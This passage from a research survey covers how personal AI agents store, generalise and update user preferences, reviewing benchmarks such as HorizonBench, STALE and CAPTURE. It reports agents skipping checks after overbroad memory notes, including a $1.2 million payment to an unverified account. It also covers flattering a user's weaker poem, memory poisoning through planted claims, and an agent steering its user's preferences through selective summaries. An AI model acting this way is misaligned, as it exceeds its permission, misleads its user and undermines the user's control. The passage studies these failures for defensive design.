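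| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After users' preferences changed in the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than an agent with no memory. It had filled its notes with confident statements, so it stopped asking and kept acting on the old preferences.

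Corrections accounted for most of PAHF's success. After the change, adding questions raised the household score by only half a point, within the margin of error, and the shopping score by 3.4 points. Questions helped more at the start, when they prevented many of the errors an agent makes while learning by trial and error. A newer model, GPT-4.1, raised PAHF's household scores to 82% and 79% but did not improve its shopping scores. The shopping results are also harder to interpret because every agent with memory did far better after the change than before it, perhaps due in part to the additional practice.

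All the users were simulated. A language model with a written profile answered the agent's questions, and in the shopping tasks an ordinary program checked each purchase and named the feature that was wrong. Preferences changed abruptly, often to their opposites, and the simulated users told the agent so, in one case with "I've completely flipped my preferences". The scores therefore measure how well an agent uses corrections that are clear and always given. Real users may leave many errors uncorrected, and some never mention that they have changed their minds.

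### Forms of storage

After the party in the fifth month keeps her awake, Ana writes to her agent, "No more late music on Saturdays, it wakes the baby." The agent could store this correction in at least four ways.

| Form | What the agent holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Editable text | "Ana does not want late music on Saturdays." |
| Structured record | Preference: no late music. Applies to: Saturdays, at home. Source: Ana's message, 12 May. Status: current. Replaces: entry of 9 January. |
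| Log | Her message, among thousands of others |
| Model weights | Slightly different values for a very large set of numbers |

**Editable text** is the easiest for Ana to check. Piskala (2026), in *MAPLE*, notes that users can see, correct and delete what such a memory holds, and that developers can trace a bad answer to the entry behind it. But a short sentence can easily leave out the circumstances in which the user spoke. PAHF's merging rule makes this worse because the merged note replaces the old one. Similar wording also doesn't reliably show that one note should replace another. A note about music on Saturdays closely resembles one about music on Sundays, but Ana may need both.

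**Structured records** keep the circumstances in separate fields. Those in *HabitusMem* (2026) have fields for what is true of the user, where it applies and whether it still holds. When a user withdraws a preference, the system keeps the record and marks it as withdrawn. If an agent deleted the record instead, it could not recognise the old preference when it came up again in different words. For example, if Ana's agent deleted the January entry and later found her old message saying that Saturday music was fine, it might relearn the outdated preference.

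A record also lets people check whether the agent obeyed. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections that one person had given to coding agents over about two months, and built 19 tasks in which those corrections applied. It then gave six models the person's preferences in different forms.

| What the model received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
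| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope, plus checks on the result | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules did not help by itself. Models sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. Results improved when the rules included the conditions under which they applied and the model's actions were checked afterward. Even then, the models ignored three in ten preferences.

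Records fail when the user's remark doesn't give enough information to fill the fields. Ana doesn't say in her message whether the rule covers a Saturday when she and the baby are away. An agent that guesses may guess wrong, and one that leaves the field blank has the same problem later. The TellOnce system keeps a rule inactive while its meaning is unclear, which is safe, but the user's correction has no effect in the meantime.

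A log preserves the user's exact words, so the agent can't distort them by summarising badly. However, finding the right passage among months of conversation is difficult. Most systems look for passages that resemble the current request, and *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes two problems with this. The search can't rank outdated passages lower, and it misses lasting preferences that have little to do with the topic of the request, such as one user's minimum rating for restaurants. A summary that a language model kept up to date worked better for that user.

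An agent can find the relevant passage and still not follow the preference in it. In tests of a memory system called *Leto* (2026), the relevant preference reached the agent in 84% of cases, compared with 12–69% for other systems. The agent followed it in 64% of those cases, or about 54% of all cases. Old entries can also affect an answer after the agent has found the newer one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for resources on Indian classical music. The agent recommends suitable ones, but links them to the user's former interest in the Pacific Islands.

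The essay *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025, revised June 2026) proposes a personal agent that stores what it learns about its user in its **model weights**, the numbers that determine how a language model behaves. Gwern argues that correcting today's models is largely wasted effort because the correction never changes the model itself. The proposed agent would train on its user's emails, chats and past sessions, and continue training on each new piece of text, a technique called dynamic evaluation. It would also keep a permanent log, so that the user could train a better model on it when one came out.

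Training the model on a user's log could capture tastes that people can't put into words, such as how they write. But Gwern estimates that such an agent would cost more than three times as much to run as an ordinary model, and suggests designing for a budget above $1,000 a month. He also acknowledges that models often use a fact less well after training on it than when it is in the text in front of them, and that training can fail to teach negations, which is a serious weakness for a preference like "no late music". Because Ana can't read the weights, she also can't delete a single fact from them. To be confident that they no longer contained her pregnancy, she would have to retrain the model on a log that doesn't mention it. Gwern was still exploring a first prototype in mid-2026, so the case for the proposal rests on argument and general research into training.

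An agent can combine these forms. If it already keeps Ana's own words in a separate log, it can link each record to the message it came from and go back to that message if the record turns out to be wrong.

### One remark becomes a general rule

Suppose Ana's agent asks her to confirm a 3-euro bus ticket, and she replies, "Just book it, you don't need to ask me." If the agent records "Ana does not want to confirm bookings", it may later sign a one-year parking contract without asking her.

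Liang, who led the work on PAHF, has since studied this failure with other colleagues. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), language models carried out small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the simulated user told it to stop asking, and the model then wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers loaded these notes into new sessions with high-stakes tasks, where a simple check would have revealed a reason to stop. In one task, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

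Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it 66–81% of the time and Opus 35–58%, depending on the type of task. The notes increased skipping as much in everyday tasks as in coding, although they all came from coding tasks.

Part of the problem is that models overgeneralize when they write notes. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. In one, the model wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". If acting without asking is right only for small chores, and 80% of later tasks are something else, an agent that follows this note literally will wrongly act without asking on all of that 80%.

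Models also generalise too far when they read. When the researchers supplied the original conversation instead of a note, the two models still skipped the check in 10–60% of cases. Keeping the user's exact words usually helps but isn't enough. Inspecting the notes is not a reliable safeguard either, because how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often the model behaved unsafely.

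The same thing happens with requests that have nothing to do with permission. After users who had suffered a loss asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6's notes led it to prefer the weaker of two poems 55% of the time, up from 21%, when it thought the user had written the weaker one. These experiments mostly covered one family of models, and the researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to bring out harm, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

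If Ana's agent interprets her permission too narrowly, she only has to answer another question, but too broad an interpretation may bind her to a contract. The agent should therefore record the narrowest reasonable version, such as "bus tickets up to 5 euros", and ask before extending it. Like a spending limit, this permission belongs in program code that the model can't reinterpret.

### Remembering how the user wants to be consulted

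Some users want to approve every step, while others want to hear only about problems. An agent can complete a task correctly and still annoy its user by asking too often or explaining too much. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 preferences of this kind, including how often an agent should ask for confirmation.

In October 2026 the same group published MemPABench, a test of whether agents remember such preferences over months of use. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated four users, who were disguised versions of characters from the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Each user had 14 preferences about how the agent should behave, with separate settings for work and personal life. The users showed what they wanted only by reacting to what the agent did, never by naming a setting. Over 99 sessions spanning four simulated months,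 five of each user's settings changed.

The researchers combined four language models with four memory systems. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged across the models. The last two columns use stricter measures. For one, the agent must be right in both work and personal life when the user's settings differ between them. For the other, it must be right both before and after a change.

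| Memory | Correct setting | Correct in both contexts | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Search of raw messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| Text file, read in full | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Told the correct setting | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Random choices would have been right 45.2% of the time. The three systems that search for relevant memories did no better than an agent without memories. They retrieved the topics of earlier sessions, but seldom how the user wanted the agent to behave. In a sample of cases, only 7 of 334 inputs from these systems gave the model a usable preference, compared with 60 of 111 from the text file. For example, one user objected to an unprompted reminder. All the systems stored the objection, but the search of raw messages retrieved the reminder without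 the objection, and the agent kept sending reminders.

The text file helped because the agent read all of it every time, but it also led the agent to apply preferences where they didn't belong. One user asked the agent, in a personal session, to handle one task at a time. The file listed this as a general rule, and most of the models applied it at work, where the user wanted something else. Ana's agent could make the same mistake if she wants no questions about rides but wants to approve every message to a neighbour. Her agent should therefore always read a short text that lists her preferences about being consulted and the area of life each one applies to.

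Models that selected the right setting did not always follow it. For five settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, the agent followed its correct selection only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the other settings. One agent selected hidden reasoning, then added a section explaining why it had picked a particular day.

An agent also shouldn't treat asking fewer questions as a goal in itself. Gwern aims for "zero wasted interruptions", and argues that an agent that never asks isn't trustworthy. When Ana tells her agent to stop asking about rides, it can no longer fill gaps in its knowledge about them by asking her, as a PAHF agent would, and has to rely on her corrections. She can only correct what she sees, so the agent should still give her a brief list of what it booked and turned down.

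## Noticing that a preference has changed

An agent that waits for corrections learns of a change only after it has acted on the old preference, and only if the user sees the result. But Ana's agent may learn of the birth weeks before a neighbour asks about a party, for instance from a midwife's visit in her calendar. It then has to judge how likely the birth is to have changed what she wants, although she has said nothing about music.

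### How often people change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, in areas such as food, daily rhythms and risk, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they expected to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it could change. Two weeks later, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

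The study had complete ratings for 470 events that took place or were under way. After 17.5% of them, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, enough to go from strongly liking something to being neutral about it. The figure depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 70% for moves of at least one point and 7% for at least four.

Some of this movement is probably noise, because people seldom rate everything the same way twice, and the estimate doesn't subtract how much ratings change when nothing happens. The participants were also unusual, in that nearly all were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Most importantly for Ana, experiences planned for the next fortnight are usually less significant than having a baby.

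### A filter for late music

The agent can't observe what Ana wants. It only sees messages, bookings and complaints, each of which is partial evidence. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, describe an assistant's memory in these terms, as tracking a hidden state that changes over time, and borrow the idea from hidden Markov models. A filter is a procedure for doing this with probabilities. It works in two steps, first allowing for the chance that the state has changed and then applying Bayes' rule to the new evidence:

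p′ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

p″ = p′a / (p′a + (1 − p′)b)

Here p is the probability that Ana tolerates late music, and q is the probability that the birth reversed her preference. The new evidence has probability a if she tolerates the music and b if she doesn't.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that she tolerates it, and takes the 17.5% from the study as a rough value for q. Learning of the birth lowers that probability to 0.95 × 0.825 + 0.05 × 0.175, or 79%. (The second term covers the small chance that she disliked the music before and has stopped minding it.) Then she complains about a party. The complaint could have another cause, such as unusually loud music or a headache. If she is four times as likely to complain when she doesn't tolerate late music as when she does, the probability falls to 49%.

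| What the agent has learned | Allowing for change | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the birth | 95% | 95% |
| The birth | 79% | 95% |
| One complaint | 49% | 83% |
| Two complaints | 19% | 54% |
| Three complaints | 6% | 23% |

An agent that assumes preferences never change treats the first two complaints as exceptions. Its long experience with Ana makes it slower to notice the change, because all of that experience predates the birth and the agent still gives it full weight.

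The result depends on q, and 17.5% is only a rough match for it. Several related preferences moved after 17.5% of events, but on average only 2.6 of the six did, so any one preference moved that far after about 7.6% of events, leaving aside events that moved only one preference or all six. With q at 7.6%, a single complaint would leave the agent 65% sure that she tolerates the music. But a baby affects sleep more than most events do. If the agent gave the birth an even chance of reversing her view, the birth would lower that probability to 50%, and one complaint would then lower it to 20%.

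A week without complaints can also be evidence. If Ana complains after 10% of parties when she tolerates them and after 40% when she doesn't, then a party without a complaint raises the probability that she tolerates them from 79% to 85%. This holds only if she was at home and heard the party.

When no event comes to the agent's attention, it can assume a small chance each month that a preference has changed. At 2% a month, a year without any evidence lowers its confidence in an entry from 95% to 78%, so the agent trusts old entries less without deciding that any of them is wrong.

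The agent can also use the filter to decide when to ask Ana. Suppose a wrong answer to a neighbour does her 8 euros' worth of harm, whichever way it is wrong, and a question takes 50 cents' worth of her attention. When the agent is 95% sure, asking prevents an average loss of 40 cents, so it should answer the neighbour itself. At 79%, asking prevents an average loss of 1.66 euros, so the birth alone is reason enough to check with her before anyone has complained.

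### HorizonBench

A language model doesn't run this calculation unless someone builds it in. It is difficult to test whether models detect changes anyway, because real conversations don't record when or why a preference changed. Li and colleagues therefore built a generator that first decides what a simulated user wants at each point in a six-month period, then has a language model write conversations to match.

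The generator stores each user's preferences as a network, so that a change in diet can affect the choice of restaurant and then plans for going out. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five connected preferences, a rate the researchers chose to fit their human study. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences, which may or may not appear in later conversations.

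In one example, a restaurant owner seeks comfort after a breakup in September and likes replies that tell stories. During the autumn her restaurant burns, her community rebuilds it, and she wins a heritage award. By December, according to the generator's record, she prefers step-by-step plans. The day before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model under test has to pick the best of five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day. Another tells a story, which would have suited her in September. The other three fit preferences that aren't in her record.

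Including the outdated answer separates two kinds of error. A model that has lost track of the user should spread its mistakes evenly over the four wrong options, about 25% each. If the outdated answer makes up a larger share of its mistakes, the model has apparently found the old preference but failed to revise it, which Li and colleagues call a belief-update failure.

The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, and about 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. The average history is as long as a 400-page book. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and each picked the outdated reply in more than a quarter of its errors (29.2% on average).

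These models date from early 2026 or earlier. The researchers also tested two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 of the questions about changed preferences. They gave the models the full history in one version and only the relevant conversations, which were about a twentieth as long, in another. A third version added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

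| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Removing the irrelevant material didn't help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the change improved results by 22 and 11 points. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra had failed to infer the change. A paraphrase that never named the new preference helped almost as much, while an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox made no difference.

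The evidence is weaker for Gemini 4 Argon, because the sentence about the inbox also raised its score by almost five points, leaving less than six for the information itself. Yet when either model got a question wrong with the full history, it chose the outdated reply far more often than chance, in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's.

### How much of the error comes from change

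The low scores do not measure how often an assistant would misjudge a real user, because the test used only the hardest 9% of candidate questions. Li and colleagues showed each candidate to five models without the user's full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer from the wording alone. GPT-5 scored only 15.4% even on preferences that had never changed. When the researchers kept every question that at least three of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by about 12 points.

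Changes in preferences account for little of the difficulty. The 25 models averaged 27.9% on unchanged preferences and 25.1% on changed ones, a gap of 2.7 points before rounding. If they had done as well on changed preferences as on unchanged ones, their overall average would have risen from 26.3% to 27.9%, and they would still have got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong.

Another cause is that models struggle to work out preferences from long conversations, even when those preferences don't change. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on preferences that stayed the same, and performance still dropped as the history grew longer and users expressed themselves less directly. The test questions may also be a cause. In HorizonBench, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each read single replies and tried to name the preference each reply was meant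 to express. They succeeded about 82% of the time, so some replies don't clearly express any one preference.

An event doesn't always determine the user's new preference, because a wedding or a fire can change different people in different ways. Three annotators read the user's earlier preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose the new preference from five options. The majority chose the generator's answer on 86.7% of 60 questions, and all three chose it on 70%. Their task was easier than the models', because the researchers had already picked out the event and the preference it might affect. A model that misses the generator's answer may therefore still have reasoned well.

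The outdated reply's share of errors also varied with the language model that wrote the conversations. It was 38.2% on questions written by OpenAI's o3. On those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which together wrote three-quarters of the benchmark, it was only 25.7% and 24.6%, about what chance would produce.

However, the outdated reply made up a larger share of errors on easier questions. The share was 54% under the looser filter, and 48% when the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. A plausible explanation is that an old preference can mislead a model only if the model finds it. If so, better memory alone would turn some of today's random errors into confident use of outdated preferences.

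### Why search misses an unstated change

Searching for passages that resemble the current request works especially badly when the user never stated that a preference had changed. Suppose a neighbour's agent asks whether a Saturday party with music may run late. A search of Ana's records returns her remark from January that late music on Saturdays is fine, because it shares most of the request's important words. The remark is out of date, but the search misses the sign of the change, a calendar entry reading "midwife, home visit, Tuesday", because the entry shares none of those words.

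Li and colleagues could measure this because their generator records which conversation contains each event. They replaced the full history with ten messages and tried four ways of choosing them. One was BM25, a standard method that scores shared words, giving rare ones more weight. Two others compared meanings using embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, and the fourth took the ten most recent messages. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and between 40% and 43% with each of the four methods. The four other models in this test also did worse with every method than with the full history.

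BM25 found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of the questions, while choosing the same number of messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Similarity to the question therefore did not help find the cause of the change. The outdated reply also made up 37–47% of errors, compared with about 30% with the full history.

Memory systems that write notes in advance have a related problem, since they must choose what to record before they receive the question. Mem0 scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1 answering, about the same as that model's 19.3% with the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did worse with their own notes than with the conversations, even though their instructions were to record any preference that had changed and why. When answering from the notes, they could no longer infer anything they had missed while writing them.

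An agent that retrieves a user's new preference will usually retrieve the old one too, and may use the wrong one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave two small Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. When one statement held the current fact and the other three were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 45% for the older model and 88% for the newer one. The outdated versions often matched common knowledge (for example, that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*), which may have made the models especially likely to choose them, and a user's old preferences don't have that advantage.

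Where an old preference appears in a conversation can also affect whether a model relies on it. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a simulated user mentioned an old preference and said it no longer applied. Moving that remark closer to the question raised the share of outdated answers from 15% to 37% for a small Qwen model, while GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either position.

### Other tests of outdated memories

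STALE covers facts and routines as well as preferences. In one of its 400 scenarios, a user who cycles to work later mentions having broken a leg, and never mentions cycling again. STALE tests each change in three ways. The first is a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request based on the old situation, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request for a commuting plan.

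Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as a new address, Gemini answered 92% of direct questions and 71% of ordinary requests correctly, but only 30% of questions that assumed the old fact was still true. When it had to infer an indirect effect, as with the broken leg, it answered 69% of direct questions, 55% of ordinary requests and 14% of questions with the outdated assumption correctly.

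The poor results on loaded questions are especially worrying for an agent that deals with other people. A neighbour's agent may write, "As Ana doesn't mind late music on Saturdays, can we go on until two?" That agent may be repeating in good faith what Ana's agent told it in January. Ana's agent should treat the claim as a reason to check its records, not as new evidence of what she wants.

Stated changes are easier to find, but agents still miss many of them. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced Memora, a benchmark in which simulated users add, revise and withdraw information over as much as three months. An ordinary memory test gives full marks to an answer that contains the right facts, even if it also contains outdated ones. Memora deducts points for these:

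score = max(0, M − λ(1 − F))

M is the share of required facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. Suppose an answer about Ana should include three current facts and leave out one outdated one. If it includes all four, then M is 1, F is 0 and λ is 1/4, so the score is 0.75.

The six memory systems that Uddin and colleagues tested lost more points for outdated facts as the record grew, from an average of 18 out of 300 with a week of conversations to 30 with three months. The researchers also examined 25 bad recommendations from the system that was best at making them, and found that outdated memories had caused 16. For example, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

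All these users are simulated. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. In one task, a model receives a user's stored memories and a new conversation, and has to keep, add or modify entries. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.78, where 1 means that it produced every correct entry and no others. Two human annotators scored 0.84 when their entries were compared with each other in the same way, so the model was close to the level of human agreement. But GPT-5.2 also wrote the new conversations in this task, which human annotators then checked, so the task doesn't test changes that the real users went through.

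AlpsBench confirms that simple search often misses the right memory. When that memory was hidden among 1,000 others, BM25 found it 21% of the time and a small embedding model 49%. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, which read the whole list, found it about 95% of the time. An agent can avoid this problem if its profile is short enough to read in full, but it still has to recognise which entries are out of date.

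Two other studies suggest that models often detect a conflict but do too little about it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on memories that conflict in ways the record can't settle. The models were better at describing the conflict than at expressing suitable doubt or asking the question that would have resolved it. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), 83% of responses relied mainly on a known preference when that preference was settled. That share fell only to 59% when the preference was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. Annotators found that the most common error after a revision was using outdated preferences, at 25%, and the most common under uncertainty was failing to ask, at 39%.

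### Checking the profile after an event

The agent should consider the consequences of the birth when it first learns of it, since a search at the time of the request is likely to miss it. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that does this. When new information arrives, a language model looks for older entries it could affect, including those about other parts of the user's life. The model then keeps each entry, replaces it, marks it as outdated, or records that the current state is unknown. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, this raised the STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came on direct and loaded questions. On ordinary requests, which are closest to an agent's daily work, CUPMEM got only 32% right when the new information concerned the same fact and 43% when it indirectly affected another fact.

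Every STALE scenario contains a change, so the benchmark can't measure how often CUPMEM would discard a preference that still holds. In the human study, people did not show the pattern of large changes that the researchers were looking for after more than four in five events. This suggests that an agent that discarded all related preferences after every event would usually lose good information.

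Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, offer a milder response. Their system links each memory to the ones that depend on it. If the user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, it marks the old address as replaced and marks conclusions drawn from it, such as assumptions about the commute, as needing verification. It deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. On 300 questions, the system made 3 errors with the verification marks and 11 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also supplied the links between older memories, which a working agent would have to discover on its own.

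When Ana's agent sees the midwife's visit, it could mark its entries about noise, evenings and travel for checking, and lower its confidence in each as the filter does. It doesn't have to ask about them all at once. When a neighbour next proposes a party, it can ask Ana, "Is late music on Saturdays still all right?" The question doesn't mention the baby, so it won't reveal anything if someone else sees her phone.

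## Deciding which changes to follow

Ana won't always be free to answer questions, so the agent often has to interpret new evidence on its own. Suppose her profile still lists late music on Saturdays as fine. At half past midnight after a Saturday party, the agent finds a new message under her name: "Please get them to stop the music." She may have changed her mind, but there are at least four other possible explanations for the message.

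### Five explanations for one message

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it | What to do with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana changed | Since the birth she minds late music every week | She also objects on ordinary Saturdays, and a known event could explain it | Replace the entry, but keep the old one with its dates |
| The situation differs | Her parents are staying and go to bed early | She objects when they visit and not otherwise | Add the visits as an exception |
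| The agent was wrong before | In January she meant music until midnight, and the agent stored no end time | Her original message doesn't support the entry | Correct the entry and review earlier answers that relied on it |
| Ana is in a passing state | She has a headache | She mentions only tonight, and doesn't object the next Saturday | Leave the entry unchanged |
| Someone tampered with the memory | Another person's text reached the agent as if Ana had written it | The text came from outside, and Ana doesn't recognise it | Set the claim aside and tell Ana |

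The agent can decide what to do that night separately from what to store. Unless someone has tampered with the memory, Ana wants the music to stop, so the agent can write to the neighbours at once and wait to change her profile until it knows more. If it suspects tampering, it should ask her to confirm the request before it writes to them.

An agent can use a record of several Saturdays to tell a new preference from a special occasion. If Ana objects on three Saturdays when her parents are staying and on none of the other five, her profile needs an exception for their visits. A changed mind is harder to tell from an old mistake, because both require replacing the entry. If Ana changed her mind in April, the agent's answers in February were right, but if she always meant midnight, it misrepresented her each time it agreed to a later party and may have standing promises to take back. An agent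 that kept only its own summary of her January message cannot tell which happened.

Temporary states can strongly affect what people ask for. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which hunger and arousal changed how impatient people were and how they judged risks. The agent should still take a request made in such a state seriously, but it should be slower to carry it out if the result is hard to undo. If Ana, awake at half past midnight, tells the agent to ask the neighbours for quiet and to vote for a permanent ban on parties, it should ask for quiet now and check with her about the ban the next day.

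The user may also have no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the material that people rate to train chatbots. The researchers couldn't think of a stable preference anyone might have about answering a greeting with "Hi there! How can I help you?" If Ana answers differently each time the agent asks how to word a reminder, the agent should probably stop asking.

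How much weight older answers deserve also depends on why newer ones contradict them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests reweighting a person's answers when the change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise when the answers only fluctuate. Suppose Ana's last six answers about parties were four yeses followed by two noes. Only the noes matter if she has changed, but the yeses are still the better guide if the noes came from two bad evenings.

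### Separating real changes from tampering

Web pages, shared documents and the output of other programs can end up in an agent's memory, so people other than the user can affect what the agent believes about the user. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory system that tries to keep out claims that enter this way while still following real changes in the user's preferences.

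CAPTURE first uses a small language model to extract any claim about the user's preferences, along with its source, where it applies and whether it sounds permanent. A second model, the gate, compares the claim with the user's history and chooses one of six actions. It can keep the current entry, add a new one, narrow the entry to certain situations, revise it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user. It asks when no action is clearly the most likely, with a set limit of about one question every twelve turns.

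A quarantined claim can't influence the agent's replies, and CAPTURE discards it after 14 days unless further evidence supports it. Replacing a lasting preference takes at least two clear messages from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session. A single complaint about music would therefore not overwrite what Ana's agent had learned over months, although the agent might ask her about it.

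The system stores accepted claims in three layers, for lasting values, preferences that depend on the setting, and passing goals. Confidence in an entry decays as e^(−γd) over d days without confirmation, with γ set at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 for the three layers. After a week, 93% of the confidence remains for a lasting value, 50% for a setting-dependent preference and 3% for a passing goal. The rate for passing goals suits Ana's headache, but the rate for setting-dependent preferences would be too fast for her wish for quiet when her parents stay, if they visit only twice a year.

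A simpler defence would accept new claims only if they come directly from the user. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that considers only a claim's source and how long ago anything last confirmed the old preference:

planted claims accepted + real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Both terms on the left are rates between 0 and 1. The distance δ measures how differently real and planted claims are distributed on those two features, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never overlap. In a test on 480 matched pairs, the estimated distance was 0.335, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 0.665. The filter based on source accepted 20.8% of planted claims and rejected 45.6% of real changes, and these rates add up to almost exactly that minimum. A system can do better only by using more of the user's history or asking the user.

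The researchers generated 2,400 short histories for 480 simulated users. Some users' preferences never changed. Others' changed abruptly, gradually, back and forth between two options, or in only one setting. Other histories contained sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints, planted claims, or conflicts between the user's wishes and safety. The table gives results in percent for 96 users whose histories the researchers held back for testing.

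| Method | Real changes followed | Planted claims that affected replies | Harmless remarks stored as changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 85.7 | 51.6 | 41.2 |
| Accept only the user's own channel | 74.1 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 82.1 | 15.9 | 12.4 |
| CAPTURE | 83.5 | 11.5 | 8.9 |

The simpler model also did well, so most of the improvement came from training on labelled examples. CAPTURE was particularly good at recognising when a preference had changed in only one setting, narrowing the entry in 71% of these cases, compared with 4% for a system that replaced old statements with new ones. Its advantage over the source filter was largest when users had pasted someone else's text into the conversation, because the filter treats pasted text as the user's own.

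When attackers adapted to the system, however, planted claims succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the source filter, a difference that could be due to chance. CAPTURE missed real changes mainly when users signalled them indirectly, as when Ana has a baby but says nothing about music.

To test the system on real histories, Hossain and colleagues had 40 people use an assistant without a lasting memory for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, participants labelled every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context, or incorrect. The researchers then replayed the histories to each memory system, with six planted claims per person that the participants never saw.

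CAPTURE's replies beat those of an assistant with no memory in 67.5% of comparisons. The best method without a trained gate scored 63.0%, and the source filter scored 58.5%. Planted claims affected CAPTURE 12% of the time and the filter 15%, but with 40 people this difference is too small to be conclusive. When CAPTURE asked a question in the replay, a program answered with the participant's own label, so the answers were always right. On HorizonBench, which has changing preferences but no tampering, CAPTURE was about as accurate at revising beliefs as the method that favours recent statements.

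CAPTURE has no separate action for entries that turn out to have been wrong from the start. Participants could label such entries incorrect, but the system would revise them without reviewing earlier decisions that had relied on them.

### When the agent caused the change

An agent can also change what its user wants. Suppose it is easier for Ana's agent to accept parties than to refuse them. In its weekly summaries, it mentions how friendly the neighbours are but leaves out how late the music went on. By the end of the year, Ana says she doesn't mind the noise. If the agent asks her to confirm this, she will sincerely say so again.

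Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose judgment should decide whether an agent did well in such a case. Standard training methods add up rewards over time as if a person always judged in the same way. The researchers instead write the total as

Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the agent's action and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. The letter θ stands for the state of mind from which the person judges, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, so its designers have to choose which θ to use.

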